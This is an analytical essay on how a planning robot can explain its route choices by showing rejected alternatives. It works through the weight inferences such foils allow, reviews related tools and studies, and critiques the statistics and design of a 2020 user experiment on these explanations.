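The search for a faster route still uses the robot's weights for collisions and intrusiveness, which matters if the user's weights differ. Suppose the office has the original four routes and a new one, F, which takes 4 minutes, has 0.7 expected collisions and disturbs nobody. Suppose also that a user's weights match the robot's except that the user considers a collision as bad as 14 minutes of delay, rather than 30.

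| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Intrusiveness points | Robot's total | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| B (foil for time) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| C (foil for intrusiveness) | 12 | 0.2 | 1 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| D (foil for collisions) | 16 | 0.1 | 3 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| F (never mentioned) | 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 25.0 | 13.8 |

Routes B and F are both faster than A. If the cap is at least 5 minutes but less than 10, the search returns B, because at the robot's rate the extra 0.1 collisions on route F outweigh its lower intrusiveness. The search for a less intrusive route returns C for a similar reason. A user who carefully compares A with all three foils will conclude that A is the best route for them, but F would have been better.

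One rejected alternative per objective can show some of the tradeoffs, but it cannot prove that the robot's plan suits the user. More alternatives would show more of the tradeoffs, although the user would have to read more comparisons.

### What the robot tells the user

The robot begins by describing the chosen plan and its expected values. For each foil, it then fills in a template:

> I could [gains] by [alternative plan] instead. However, this would [losses]. I decided not to do that because [the gains] is not worth [the losses].

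A picture of the foil goes with the text. For the three foils in the original office, the explanations would be roughly as follows:

> I could reduce the travel time by 5 minutes by taking route B instead. However, this would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.4. I decided not to do that because the decrease in travel time is not worth the increase in expected collisions. I could be somewhat intrusive at 1 location rather than 3 by taking route C instead. However, this would increase the travel time by 2 minutes. I decided not to do that because the decrease in intrusiveness is not worth the increase in travel time. I could reduce the expected number of collisions by 0.1 by taking route D instead. However, this would increase the travel time by 6 minutes. I decided not to do that because the decrease in expected collisions is not worth the increase in travel time.

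If no other plan would do better on an objective, the robot says that its plan has the best possible value for that objective. If route C did not exist, for example, the robot would say that no route is less intrusive than A.

These explanations give amounts, mostly in units that people understand, whereas Why-Plan uses phrases such as "somewhat shorter" and "a lot less crowded". They also cover the whole plan. Sukkerd and colleagues contrast this with reward decomposition, which splits a learning agent's reward into meaningful parts so that people can compare individual actions. People would then have to work out for themselves where each action would eventually lead.

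The template doesn't include the weights. Its verdict only bounds the exchange rate between objectives, and it is even less informative when the rejected alternative is worse on several objectives. In one of Garlan's examples, a robot plans a 5-minute route that is somewhat intrusive and has 0.2 expected collisions. It rejects a 4-minute route that is very intrusive and has 0.4 expected collisions, because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions and intrusiveness. A listener can't tell whether the robot would have rejected the faster route for the extra collisions alone.

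Sukkerd and colleagues say that an explanation should describe how much each value contributes to the plan's total cost, and Garlan and Schmerl describe comparing foils by their costs as well as their values. But neither the template nor Garlan's worded examples include these costs. With them, the office robot would say that route A's 10 minutes contribute 10 to the total, its 0.2 expected collisions contribute 6, and its intrusiveness contributes 1.5. A listener could then divide 6 by 0.2 and find that the robot counts one collision as equal to 30 minutes.

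Raw weights could mislead users, because the planner may rescale the objectives before applying them. Suppose it divides minutes by 20, so that typical trips score between 0 and 1, and leaves collisions unscaled. It would then need weights of 20 for time and 30 for collisions to make the same choices as before. A user who saw those weights might think collisions matter only slightly more than time, even though the robot still accepts 30 minutes of delay to avoid one collision. Stating the exchange rate directly would avoid this confusion.

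### What the designer has to supply

The method takes a lot of preparation. The designer has to describe the relevant features of every location and action, write a function for each objective, define the degrees of any made-up scale, and supply the vocabulary. They also have to set the weights, the caps and the penalties for exceeding them.

Somebody must also design a way to draw the plans. Sukkerd and colleagues built a graphical display for their robot and left the general problem of summarising a policy to others. A line on a map works well for a delivery route, but it is harder to see how a single picture could show a policy for scheduling appointments at an outpatient clinic, another use Garlan proposes. If users can't understand the alternative, knowing its gains and losses will help them much less.

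The planner must also minimise a weighted sum of expected values. Wohlrab (2022) notes that designers of self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own behaviour as conditions change, often define preferences this way. But such a planner treats a 60% chance of one collision and a 10% chance of six as equally bad, since both average 0.6 collisions. People who worry more about a series of crashes than about a single bump would disagree, but they would see the same number in the robot's explanation in both cases.

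A constant exchange rate also can't represent a deadline. If the package must arrive within 15 minutes and any arrival time before then is equally good, the robot should reject Route D, which takes 16 minutes. But the template would produce the wrong reason, that 0.1 fewer expected collisions are not worth 6 extra minutes. The first 5 of those minutes make no difference, and only the last one makes the package late.

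## What rejected alternatives reveal about the planner's weights

The office robot says that saving five minutes is not worth 0.4 more expected collisions. A listener who knows that the robot minimises a weighted sum can use this to work out a minimum for how many minutes avoiding a collision is worth to it, though not the exact number. If avoiding 0.4 collisions is worth at least 5 minutes, avoiding a whole collision is worth at least 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 minutes.

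The same step works for any foil. The robot takes route A rather than a foil $F$ only if A's weighted total is no higher, which means that

$$\sum_i k_i\,\bigl(J_i(A)-J_i(F)\bigr)\le 0 .$$

The explanation gives the differences in brackets, so only the weights $k_i$ are unknown. Each foil provides one linear inequality on them. Let $r_c$ be the number of minutes the robot accepts to avoid one expected collision, and $r_p$ the number it accepts to avoid one point of intrusiveness, which here means passing through one semi-private room.

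| Rejected route | Gain | Loss | Inequality | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 minutes | 0.4 collisions | $5 \le 0.4\,r_c$ | $r_c \ge 12.5$ |
| C | 2 points | 2 minutes | $2\,r_p \le 2$ | $r_p \le 1$ |
| D | 0.1 collisions | 6 minutes | $0.1\,r_c \le 6$ | $r_c \le 60$ |

The robot's actual rates are 30 minutes per collision and half a minute per point, which satisfy all three limits. But from those limits, a listener can work out only that a collision counts for between 12.5 and 60 minutes, and a semi-private room for at most one minute.

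However many foils the plan is compared with, they can reveal at most the ratios between the weights, because only the ratios affect what the robot chooses. Roijers and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

The arithmetic also assumes that the planner has a constant exchange rate between time and collisions. If the robot rejects route D for missing a 15-minute deadline, a listener who does the same arithmetic will wrongly conclude that a collision is worth at most 60 minutes.

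### Why the listener needs foils on both sides

Rejecting route B does not by itself set an upper limit on how heavily the robot weighs a collision. The robot would reject B whether it counted a collision as 13 minutes or 13 hours. To rule out 13 hours, the listener needs a rejected route that is safer than A but slower, such as D.

In the office example, the weight on intrusiveness has an upper limit, but the listener can only assume that it is positive, so it could be close to zero. A rejected route that was faster but more intrusive would give a lower limit. Suppose route G takes 7 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and passes through ten semi-private rooms. Its total is 18, so the robot still takes A. Rejecting G shows that its seven extra rooms count for at least as much as the 3 minutes it would save, or about 26 seconds per room.

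However, the method of Sukkerd and colleagues offers only one faster foil, which would be G instead of B. Excluding travel time, G's cost is 11 and B's is 19.5, so the search returns G whenever the cap on travel time allows it. The listener would then get a lower limit on intrusiveness but not on collisions. Three objectives have two exchange rates, each needing a lower and an upper limit, but the robot shows at most three foils. If each foil trades one objective against time, at least one of the four limits must be missing.

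A foil that differs on all three objectives gives a limit that is harder to use, because the limit on one weight depends on another. Route F, which takes 4 minutes, has 0.7 expected collisions and disturbs nobody, would give $r_c \ge 12 + 6\,r_p$. If disturbing a semi-private room counts for almost nothing, a collision must count for at least 12 minutes, but if it counts for one minute, the limit rises to 18. Few people would work out this dependence from a sentence about gains and losses.

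### Near-ties give the tightest limits

How tight a limit is depends on how close the robot came to choosing the foil. When a foil differs from A only in minutes and collisions, the gap between the limit and the robot's actual rate is the difference in the two routes' weighted totals divided by their difference in collisions. Route B's total is 7 higher than A's and it has 0.4 more collisions, so its limit is 7 / 0.4 = 17.5 minutes per collision below the actual rate of 30.

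Suppose the office had two more routes with the same intrusiveness as A. One takes 8 minutes with 0.28 expected collisions, and the other takes 13 minutes with 0.12. Their totals are 17.9 and 18.1, just above A's 17.5. If the planner rejected both, that would show that it counts a collision as between 25 and 37.5 minutes, a much narrower range than 12.5 to 60.

A foil can resemble the chosen plan without being a near-tie. Route E, which a search for a very small improvement would return, is closer to A than B is on both time and collisions. But E saves only one minute and adds 0.3 collisions, so rejecting it shows only that the planner treats a collision as at least as bad as 3.3 extra minutes.

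Near-ties may not be the best foils to show a user, either. A user whose priorities are similar to the robot's will have trouble choosing between two almost equally good plans, and will lose little by choosing wrongly. A foil with a much higher total is easier to judge but rules out fewer possible weights.

### Where the robot would switch routes

The limits also show how far the robot's priorities would have to move before it behaved differently. If the other weights stay fixed and the weight on a collision is $k$, the totals are

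$$A: 11.5+0.2k, \qquad B: 6.5+0.6k, \qquad C: 12.5+0.2k, \qquad D: 17.5+0.1k .$$

Each route's total is a straight line in the collision weight $k$, and it rises faster for routes with more collisions. Routes A and B tie at $k = 12.5$, where both totals are 14. Route B has the lowest total when $k$ is below 12.5, A when it is between 12.5 and 60, and D when it is above 60. Route C's total is always one more than A's, so changing the collision weight alone cannot make C the best route. The robot could tell the user, "I would take route B if I counted a collision as less than 12.5 minutes." Changing the building might also make B the best route, but the map is fixed here.

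This sentence is stronger than the inequality justifies. Suppose the office also has a route F, whose total is $4+0.7k$. Rejecting B still proves that a collision counts for at least 12.5 minutes. But A now loses its lead to F at $k = 15$, and the robot would not switch to B at any value of $k$. The robot has to check the plans it hasn't mentioned before it names a switching point.

Roijers (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describes optimistic linear support, which does this without listing every plan by running an ordinary planner with a few carefully chosen weights. In the original office, the method could start with a tiny collision weight, which gives B, and a huge one, which gives D. Those two routes tie at $k = 22$, so the method runs the planner there next and finds A, whose weighted total is 15.9, against 19.7 for B and D. A ties with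 B at $k = 12.5$ and with D at $k = 60$. Running the planner at both of these weights finds nothing better, so the search is complete after five runs.

The method can stop there because each plan's total, plotted against the weights, is a straight line. The lowest totals found so far form a bent line, and any undiscovered plan whose line passed below it would also pass below it at a bend or an end. With an exact planner, the method finds a best plan for every possible set of weights. Roijers reports that for two or three objectives, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of these best plans.

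### A foil that no weights would select

Showing a foil from every direction would still leave two problems, which are easier to see in a smaller example. A robot scores routes on travel time in minutes and risk in points, and it counts each point as 2 minutes. It caps travel time at 9 minutes to find a faster foil.

| Route | Minutes | Risk | Robot's total | Total for a user who counts a point as 1 minute |
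|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 10 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Shown as the foil | 9 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| Never shown | 2 | 10 | 22 | 12 |

Both other routes meet the cap, and the search returns the 9-minute one because it has less risk. The robot explains that it could save one minute by accepting two more points of risk, and that no route has less risk than its own.

No weights could make the foil, the 9-minute route, the best one. It beats the chosen 10-minute route only if a point of risk counts for less than half a minute, and it beats the 2-minute route only if a point counts for more than 1.75 minutes. If a user prefers the 9-minute route, the designer can't satisfy them by adjusting the weights. As the weight on risk falls, the robot keeps to the 10-minute route until a point counts for 1.33 minutes, then switches directly to the 2-minute route.

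The other problem, which route F also caused in the office, is that the user never hears about the route that suits them best. A user who gives minutes and risk equal weight scores the chosen route at 14 and the foil at 15, but would have scored the 2-minute route best, at 12. The explanation also hides the disagreement about priorities. Rejecting the foil shows only that the robot counts a point of risk as at least half a minute, which is consistent with the user's rate of one minute. Rejecting the 2-minute route would have shown that the robot counts a point as at least 1.33 minutes, more than the user does. In this example a cap of 5 minutes would have revealed the missing route, but the designer would have had to know what cap to set.

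The 9-minute route loses under all weights because a mixture of the other two beats it, as with the (10, 10) route in the earlier example. Taking the chosen route four times out of five and the 2-minute route otherwise gives an average of 8.4 minutes and 5.2 points of risk. In any finite set of plans, a Pareto-optimal plan has the lowest total under some positive weights unless a mixture of other plans is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

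Roijers and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the plans that some weights would select, as does *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). The convex hull is always part of the Pareto front, and according to Roijers, a set containing a best plan for every choice of weights is typically much smaller than one covering the whole front. This suggests that foils like the 9-minute route may be common when the search excludes randomised plans, as Sukkerd and colleagues' search does.

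Such a foil may still be worth showing, because people's preferences need not follow a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no fixed prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable. Likewise, if a robot's user prefers the 9-minute route, a weighted sum doesn't describe what they want. The robot's reply that the time saved "is not worth" the risk suggests instead that the user and the robot disagree only about how to weight time against risk.

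### Generating plans for many different weights

Instead of searching for alternatives to one plan, a program can vary the weights and examine which plans result. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, took this approach to help people choose weights in the first place. They ran a planner about 200 times for each of two systems, with weights spread evenly over the possible combinations. For every run they recorded the weights, the plan's value on each objective and its action in each state, and then used four standard techniques to summarise the results:

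| Technique | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Finds which numerical variables account for most of the differences between plans, and which rise and fall together |
| Multiple correspondence analysis | Does the same for choices such as where to go from a junction |
| k-means clustering | Sorts the plans into groups with similar features |
| Decision tree learning | Predicts an action from the weights through a series of thresholds |

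Their first system was a delivery robot much like the one in the office, with travel time, collisions and intrusiveness as its objectives. The map had 69 locations (39 public, 14 semi-private and 16 private), and the researchers placed these and the obstacles at random. The 215 plans fell into four groups, which they labelled fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. The intrusiveness-avoidant plans had many collisions, and the collision-avoidant plans passed through many private areas.

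One junction, L11, separated the groups well. Collision-avoidant plans usually went from there to a private location, intrusiveness-avoidant plans went to a public one, and fast and balanced plans usually avoided the junction. The decision tree linked these choices to the weights. For example, with weights of 0.4 on time and 0.3 on each of the other objectives, the robot went to the private location. Someone who knows the tree and sees the robot turn towards the public location can infer that its weight on intrusiveness is high and its weight on collisions is low.

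The second system, DARTSim, simulates a fleet of drones that has to detect targets without being shot down. The drones can change altitude, fly in a loose or tight formation, and switch electronic countermeasures on or off. Tight formations and countermeasures protect them but make them more likely to miss targets. The 200 plans formed three groups, which the researchers called risk-taking, destruction-avoidant and extremely destruction-avoidant.

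With only two objectives, it is easy to see the weights at which the plan changes. Wohlrab and colleagues looked at a state early in the mission where the drones are at altitude 3 in a tight formation with countermeasures on. If the weight on avoiding destruction is below 0.82, the drones descend by two levels, which helps them find targets. Between 0.82 and 0.91 they stay level, and from 0.91 upwards they climb. Since the two weights sum to 1, avoiding destruction needs about 4.6 times the weight of finding targets before the drones stop descending, and about ten times before they climb. A designer who thought 0.7 was a cautious weight would learn that the drones still make the risky descent.

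Some of the other findings are weaker evidence about the systems than they seem. In the delivery robot analysis, all three weights were negatively correlated, and Wohlrab and colleagues conclude from this that people have to decide what to prioritise. But they had made the weights sum to 1, so raising one had to lower the others. The same correlation would appear even on a map where a single route was best on every objective. The number of groups also depended on how they encoded the plans. When they turned the drones' actions into changes of altitude, the best number of groups was five, all of similar size. When they treated the actions as categories, it was three, and one group contained 81.5% of the plans.

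### What the summaries gain and lose

Wohlrab and colleagues tested whether their approach was feasible and how much it simplified the data, but not whether people could use it. For the drones, multiple correspondence analysis cut 80 variables to 35, and its two main dimensions accounted for 56% of the variation between plans. For the delivery robot, it cut 35 variables to 25, and the two dimensions accounted for 78%. Principal component analysis removed only one or two variables from each system. The automatic groups matched the researchers' manual labels fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 (F1 combines precision and completeness). The researchers also worked out what data the approach would need for each of 24 published example systems, but ran the analysis on only one of them, DARTSim.

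This approach would have found the 2-minute route, which was missing from the example with minutes and risk. If the weights on minutes and risk sum to 1, that route is best whenever the weight on risk is below about 0.57, so an even spread of weights would produce it many times. No weights would produce the 9-minute route, but a search with a cap on travel time can return it for a user who wants that compromise.

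A person standing in front of the robot also loses the direct answer that a single foil provides. They may know that the robot's plan belongs to the collision-avoidant group, but not how many minutes another route would have saved or how many more collisions it would have risked. Wohlrab and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting their plots takes expertise. Generating the delivery robot's plans took 43 seconds on a laptop, and drawing the plots took another 20. They intend the approach for training people to set weights rather than for continuous use while a system runs.

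OBJUST, a later tool presented in *What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, 2024), combines adjustable weights with individual foils. Users set priorities with sliders and see the resulting path on a map. Beside it, the tool shows the best path for each objective alone, a table of costs and a short explanation in words. In the example with minutes and risk, it would show the 2-minute route because it is the fastest.

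The researchers asked seven people with backgrounds in software, management or design to think aloud while using OBJUST on maps with 6 and 37 locations. In earlier interviews without the tool, nobody could satisfactorily explain why a path was best unless only one objective mattered. As participants used OBJUST, their explanations improved from task to task, and everyone named the table of costs among their favourite features. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

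But a slider setting in OBJUST doesn't always represent the same trade-off between objectives, because the tool divides each cost by the lowest cost that any path on the map achieves for that objective. On one of the researchers' small maps, the shortest path is 3.4 units long and the safest has a collision cost of 1, so equal weights make one unit of collision cost as bad as 3.4 units of travel. If the safest path had a collision cost of 2 instead, the same setting would make one unit of collision cost as bad as 1.7 units of travel. A user who learned what a setting meant on one map could therefore be wrong about how the robot would trade safety against time on the next.

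## The 2020 experiment: judging whether a robot's plan is the best one

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people judge a robot's route. Each participant received a list of prices for delay, collisions and intrusiveness, looked at the route a robot had planned, and said whether it was the best one available at those prices. People who saw the robot's tradeoff explanation were right much more often than people who saw only the route and its values. This is good evidence that the explanations help people judge a plan, but weak evidence that people learn the robot's priorities from them, because participants could answer correctly without working out anything about the robot's weights.

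### What participants saw

In the scenario, a person sends a robot to deliver a package and doesn't know whether its priorities match their own. It is hard to mark answers right or wrong against people's real preferences, so the researchers gave each participant a cost profile, a price in dollars per unit of each objective (such as $1 per second of travel time), and told them to treat it as their own preference. The robot had its own cost profile, which participants could not see.

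In half of the scenarios, the two profiles were the same, so the robot's route was also the best one for the participant. In the other half, the researchers gave the robot random weights that differed from the participant's. Different weights can still lead to the same route, but according to Garlan's 2021 slides, the robot's route in these scenarios was not the participant's best option, so the right answer was always "no".

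The study used 16 cost profiles with three scenarios each, making 48 different items, 24 matched and 24 mismatched. Every map had the same locations and connections, but the researchers placed the obstacles and the public, semi-private and private areas at random. For each of their three scenarios, participants calculated what the robot's route would cost them, said whether it was the best option, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

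Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Recruits had to live in the United States or Canada, have completed over 50,000 jobs with an approval rate above 97%, and pass a test on applying a cost profile to a plan. They could use a calculator. Each participant also judged an extra scenario with an obvious answer, in which the robot's route was either the only sensible one or a very bad one. The researchers excluded seven people who got this scenario or the cost calculations badly wrong.

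That left 49 people in the control group and 50 in the treatment group (Garlan's slides reverse these numbers). The researchers had assigned participants to the groups at random. Both groups saw the robot's route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The treatment group also saw one to three foils, depending on how many objectives another route could have improved. Each foil came with a picture, its gains and losses, and the robot's statement that the gains were not worth the losses.

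### How much the explanations helped

The 99 participants gave 297 answers. Sukkerd and colleagues analysed them with mixed-effects regression, which accounts for differences in participants' ability and item difficulty. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A mismatch between the robot's weights and the participant's multiplied the odds by 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.70).

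In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", and Garlan's slides repeat this. The phrase treats odds as if they were probabilities. Anyone who is right more than about 26% of the time without help can't become 3.8 times as likely to be right, because the result would exceed 100%. The published coefficients give the probability of a correct answer as

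$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.75\,+\,1.34E\,-\,1.01M)}},$$

where $E$ is 1 if the participant has an explanation and $M$ is 1 if the weights don't match, and each is 0 otherwise. The table applies this formula and does the same with the coefficients for the other two measures.

| Robot's weights | Explanation | Correct | Confidence (0 to 4) | Combined score (−4 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as participant's | No | 68% | 2.83 | 0.86 |
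| Same as participant's | Yes | 89% | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| Different | No | 44% | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Different | Yes | 75% | 3.24 | 1.48 |

These figures are calculated from the coefficients and are not group averages reported by the researchers. The percentages are for an average participant judging an average item. Averaging over the variation between participants and items instead would move each percentage less than two percentage points towards 50%. On these figures, an explanation made a correct answer about 1.3 times as likely when the weights matched and 1.7 times as likely when they didn't.

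The size of the improvement is uncertain. If the control group's percentages are held fixed, the confidence interval corresponds to 81% to 94% correct with explanations in matched scenarios, and 61% to 85% in mismatched ones. The model also assumes that explanations multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount in both kinds of scenario. Sukkerd and colleagues made this assumption because they found no statistically significant difference in the effect, but 297 answers may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

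Without explanations, people did little better than guessing. They accepted the robot's route 68% of the time when it was their best option and 56% of the time when it wasn't. With explanations, the two rates were 89% and 25%. Garlan's slides describe a tendency to agree with the robot when it gives no explanation, and call this bad news if the robot's priorities differ from the user's. The tendency is understandable, because participants have to find a better route to reject the robot's, and those who don't find one will probably assume that the robot's is the best.

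### Confidence and the combined score

Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74), which Sukkerd and colleagues class as a medium effect. A mismatch made people much worse at the task but had no detectable effect on their confidence (p = 0.89). In mismatched scenarios, people without explanations were wrong more often than right, yet about as confident as in matched ones.

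Greater confidence is only useful if people are right, so the researchers also calculated a combined score, which counts a participant's confidence as positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. Explanations raised the score by 1.72 (interval 1.03 to 2.42), and a mismatch lowered it by 1.10 (interval 0.38 to 1.81).

The score rises when people answer correctly more often, so it doesn't only measure whether they know when they are right. Even if a participant's confidence had nothing to do with whether a particular answer was correct, the improvements in correctness and confidence in the table would raise the score by about 1.7, which is almost exactly the increase the researchers observed. The combined score therefore adds no evidence that explanations made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

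All three measures also count every mistake equally. A participant who accepts a route that costs them 10 cents too much gets the same mark as one who accepts a route that costs $100 too much. Sukkerd and colleagues don't report how much worse the mismatched routes were, so we can't tell how much money the explanations would have saved.

### Answering without knowing the robot's weights

A participant in the treatment group could solve the task by pricing the rejected alternatives. Suppose someone in the office example has a cost profile of $1 per minute, $5 per expected collision and 50 cents per semi-private room. The robot proposes route A and explains that route B would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions. For this person, B saves $5 and adds $2, making it $3 cheaper than A. They can therefore correctly answer "no", A is not the best plan, without knowing the robot's weights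 or even that it has any.

The experiment also steered people towards this method. Participants had already passed a test on applying a cost profile, and in every scenario they had to calculate the total cost of the robot's route. Those in the treatment group only needed to repeat the calculation for the foils. Those in the control group had to find alternatives on the map and estimate their values before they could compare costs. Much of the difference between the groups may come from the treatment group being given the alternatives and their values.

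Pricing the foils always gives the right answer when the weights match, because no route is cheaper for the participant than the robot's. The 11% error rate in those cases must come from something else, such as arithmetic mistakes or participants who didn't price the foils at all. When the weights differ, the method can also fail because the cheaper route is not among the foils, as happened with the office's route F. Sukkerd and colleagues don't report how often the treatment group saw a foil that was cheaper at the participant's prices, so we can't tell how much of the 25% error rate in mismatched scenarios was due to the participants and how much to the choice of foils.

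A participant who scored the foils could then have inferred how the robot's priorities differed from their own. In the example, the participant counts a collision as 5 minutes, but the robot rejected B, so it must count one as at least 12.5 and gives collisions more weight than the participant does. No question in the experiment required this inference, so the results don't show whether anyone made it.

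The researchers would have had to ask participants about the weights directly, for example how many seconds of delay the robot would accept to avoid a collision. Other researchers have asked people to watch demonstrations and then identify an agent's best route, as *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes.

Showing participants the robot's cost profile might have helped them even more than the foils did. The robot's route was the best option exactly when its cost profile matched the participant's, so participants who knew this and saw both profiles could have answered every question by comparing them, without looking at the map. Outside the experiment, users rarely have a cost profile to compare with the robot's, and may find it easier to say whether they would have preferred route B. The study had no group that saw the robot's cost profile,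 so it can't show which kind of explanation works better.

### Which part of the explanation helped

The treatment group saw the alternatives together with the robot's reasons for rejecting them, and no group saw the alternatives without the reasons. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the alternatives from the effect of reading the reasons.

The robot's verdict that a foil's gains were not worth its losses plausibly did some harm. Whenever the foil was cheaper for the participant, the verdict was wrong by the participant's own prices. A participant who always believed it would have accepted the robot's route in every scenario and been wrong in every mismatched one. Participants given explanations were right about 75% of the time in those scenarios, so most of them did not simply take the robot's word. They might have done better if the robot had listed the foils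 and their values without the verdict.

But the verdict may also have helped. It makes clear that the robot could have taken the other route and chose not to because of its priorities, so readers may realise that they are allowed to disagree. A third group that saw the same pictures, gains and losses without the verdict would have shown which effect was stronger.

The study also can't show whether the method for choosing foils matters. Every foil came from the optimisation that Sukkerd and colleagues designed. No group saw randomly chosen routes, or the best route for each objective alone, which would be easier to compute. Any reasonable alternative shown with its values might have helped a participant with a calculator. The experiment supports showing people alternatives, but gives no reason to find them by solving a mixed-integer program.

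In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on exercise advice, foils did not protect people from bad recommendations. The results may differ because participants in the robot study had exact prices and could check the robot's verdict against them, whereas people choosing an exercise for a fictional character had to weigh strength against flexibility by judgement. If so, the robot's explanations may be less effective for users who don't know exactly how much avoiding a collision matters to them.

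### The case for testing fit with the user's preferences

One of Sukkerd and colleagues' two reasons for choosing this task is that it indirectly measures understanding, since a correct judgement "requires the user to understand the multi-objective reasoning of the agent". The example of pricing the foils is a strong objection to this. A participant needs to understand that routes differ on several objectives and that a gain on one may mean a loss on another, but doesn't need to understand how the robot makes that trade.

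Their other reason is that judging whether a plan fits one's own preferences is useful in itself. Because they expect a robot's objectives and its user's preferences to eventually diverge, they want people to notice when this happens and adjust their trust. The finding that people without explanations usually missed a mismatch supports them. In a January 2020 report on the project, Garlan and Schmerl wrote that the explanations both communicate the robot's preferences and help users judge whether its decision is best for them. The experiment provides good evidence that the explanations help users make this judgment, but hardly any that they communicate the robot's preferences.

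For a single delivery, the second claim may be all that matters. A user who has to approve a route wants to know whether there is a better one, and once they know, they have little interest in how the robot weighs minutes against collisions. Those weights matter more to someone who wants to leave the robot unsupervised, because on a new map the old foils will no longer apply, but the robot will still count a collision as 30 minutes. The experiment provided new foils with every scenario and did not test whether people who had seen explanations could judge or predict the robot's later choices without them.

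The benefit in daily use would also depend on how often robots and users disagree. Half of the scenarios in the experiment were mismatched, which is probably more than a well-adjusted robot would produce. If only 10 plans in 100 were mismatched and people judged them as accurately as in the experiment, people with explanations would correctly reject about 7 of those 10 plans and wrongly reject about 10 of the other 90, while people without explanations would correctly reject about 4 and wrongly reject about 29. Most of the benefit would then come from fewer needless objections, although people might become more inclined to accept the robot's plans if they were usually good.

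The participants were also unusual. They had completed tens of thousands of online tasks and shown that they could do the calculation. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor may have neither the patience nor the skill for it. But real users don't have to remember somebody else's prices, and seeing a concrete alternative might help them discover what they want. The study doesn't show whether these differences would make the explanations more or less useful.

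### Later studies

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. Garlan's slides outline a follow-up in which participants could ask the robot "why not?" about a route of their own before answering the same two questions about fit and confidence, but they contain no results. *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*, a later overview of the project on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, doesn't mention a replication either. It lists a think-aloud study of how people with different priorities negotiate a shared set of weights. The 14 participants found the tool's methods for detecting and resolving conflicts very useful, but they were setting a system's priorities rather than trying to work them out from a plan.

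The study closest to the 2020 experiment is the small pilot of OBJUST, the tool with adjustable weights that Wohlrab and colleagues presented in 2024. It grew out of Nilsson's 2023 master's thesis, *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*. The thesis cites the 2020 experiment and uses map data from a public repository at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sukkerd and colleagues worked. In the pilot, participants first looked for the best path by hand, then used the tool to check their answer and see why a path was best. They then rated how much each feature had helped.

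Nilsson's pilot is weaker evidence than the 2020 experiment. Nilsson recruited participants from existing contacts, mainly based on availability. The pilot had no comparison group, and four of the seven participants had already done similar tasks in an earlier round of interviews. Participants' ratings measure whether they felt that the tool helped, which can differ from whether they judged plans correctly. In the 2020 experiment, people were just as confident about mismatched routes as about matched ones.

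Two studies from 2026 address related questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* examines how people correct a robot that has the wrong priorities. Participants corrected a real robot arm by demonstrating how to do a task. The researchers told them the arm's intended objectives, which included keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop. Each participant corrected the arm under several conditions. In one, they received an explanation of which objectives the robot had not properly learned, and in others they had to rely on its observed behaviour alone. The 2020 experiment left out this correction step, which users need in order to get a better route after rejecting one.

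Like the 2020 experiment, *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) gave participants someone else's preferences. They read about a traveller and chose which of two travel plans that person would prefer. One plan met the traveller's original request, while the other broke it in exchange for some benefit. The study tested whether people judge such trades as a formula that adds up the traveller's preferences does. In some cases, the formula favoured the trade. In others, the traveller's profile gave the benefit no weight, so the formula favoured the original request. Sukkerd and colleagues took their formula as given and marked people's answers against it, so their experiment could not show whether people would agree with a weighted sum when free to judge for themselves.

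## Studies that test whether people know an agent's priorities

Unlike the 2020 experiment on judging plans, several experiments have asked people about an agent's priorities. They used explanations other than rejected whole plans, but they show how researchers can measure what people know about these priorities and how hard people find them to learn.

People can know a robot's priorities at three levels. They may know the order, for example that the office robot gives a collision more weight than a minute, and a minute more than a semi-private room. They may know the exchange rates, which for this robot are 30 minutes per collision and half a minute per semi-private room. Or they may be able to predict what the robot will do in a new situation.

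Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who thinks the robot counts a collision as 2 minutes has the order right but will wrongly expect it to take route B, which saves five minutes for 0.4 more collisions. Someone who thinks it counts a collision as 50 minutes has the rate badly wrong but will correctly expect route A, because any rate between 12.5 and 60 minutes leads to that prediction. Someone who knows the exact rates may still predict wrongly in a new building because they don't know where the boxes are.

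The order of the robot's priorities also depends on the amounts being compared. One collision counts for more than a minute but less than an hour. On route A, time contributes 10 to the robot's total and collisions only 6, even though the weight per collision is 30 times the weight per minute. People could therefore reasonably give either answer to the question "Does the robot care more about speed or safety?"

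### Scoring what people know

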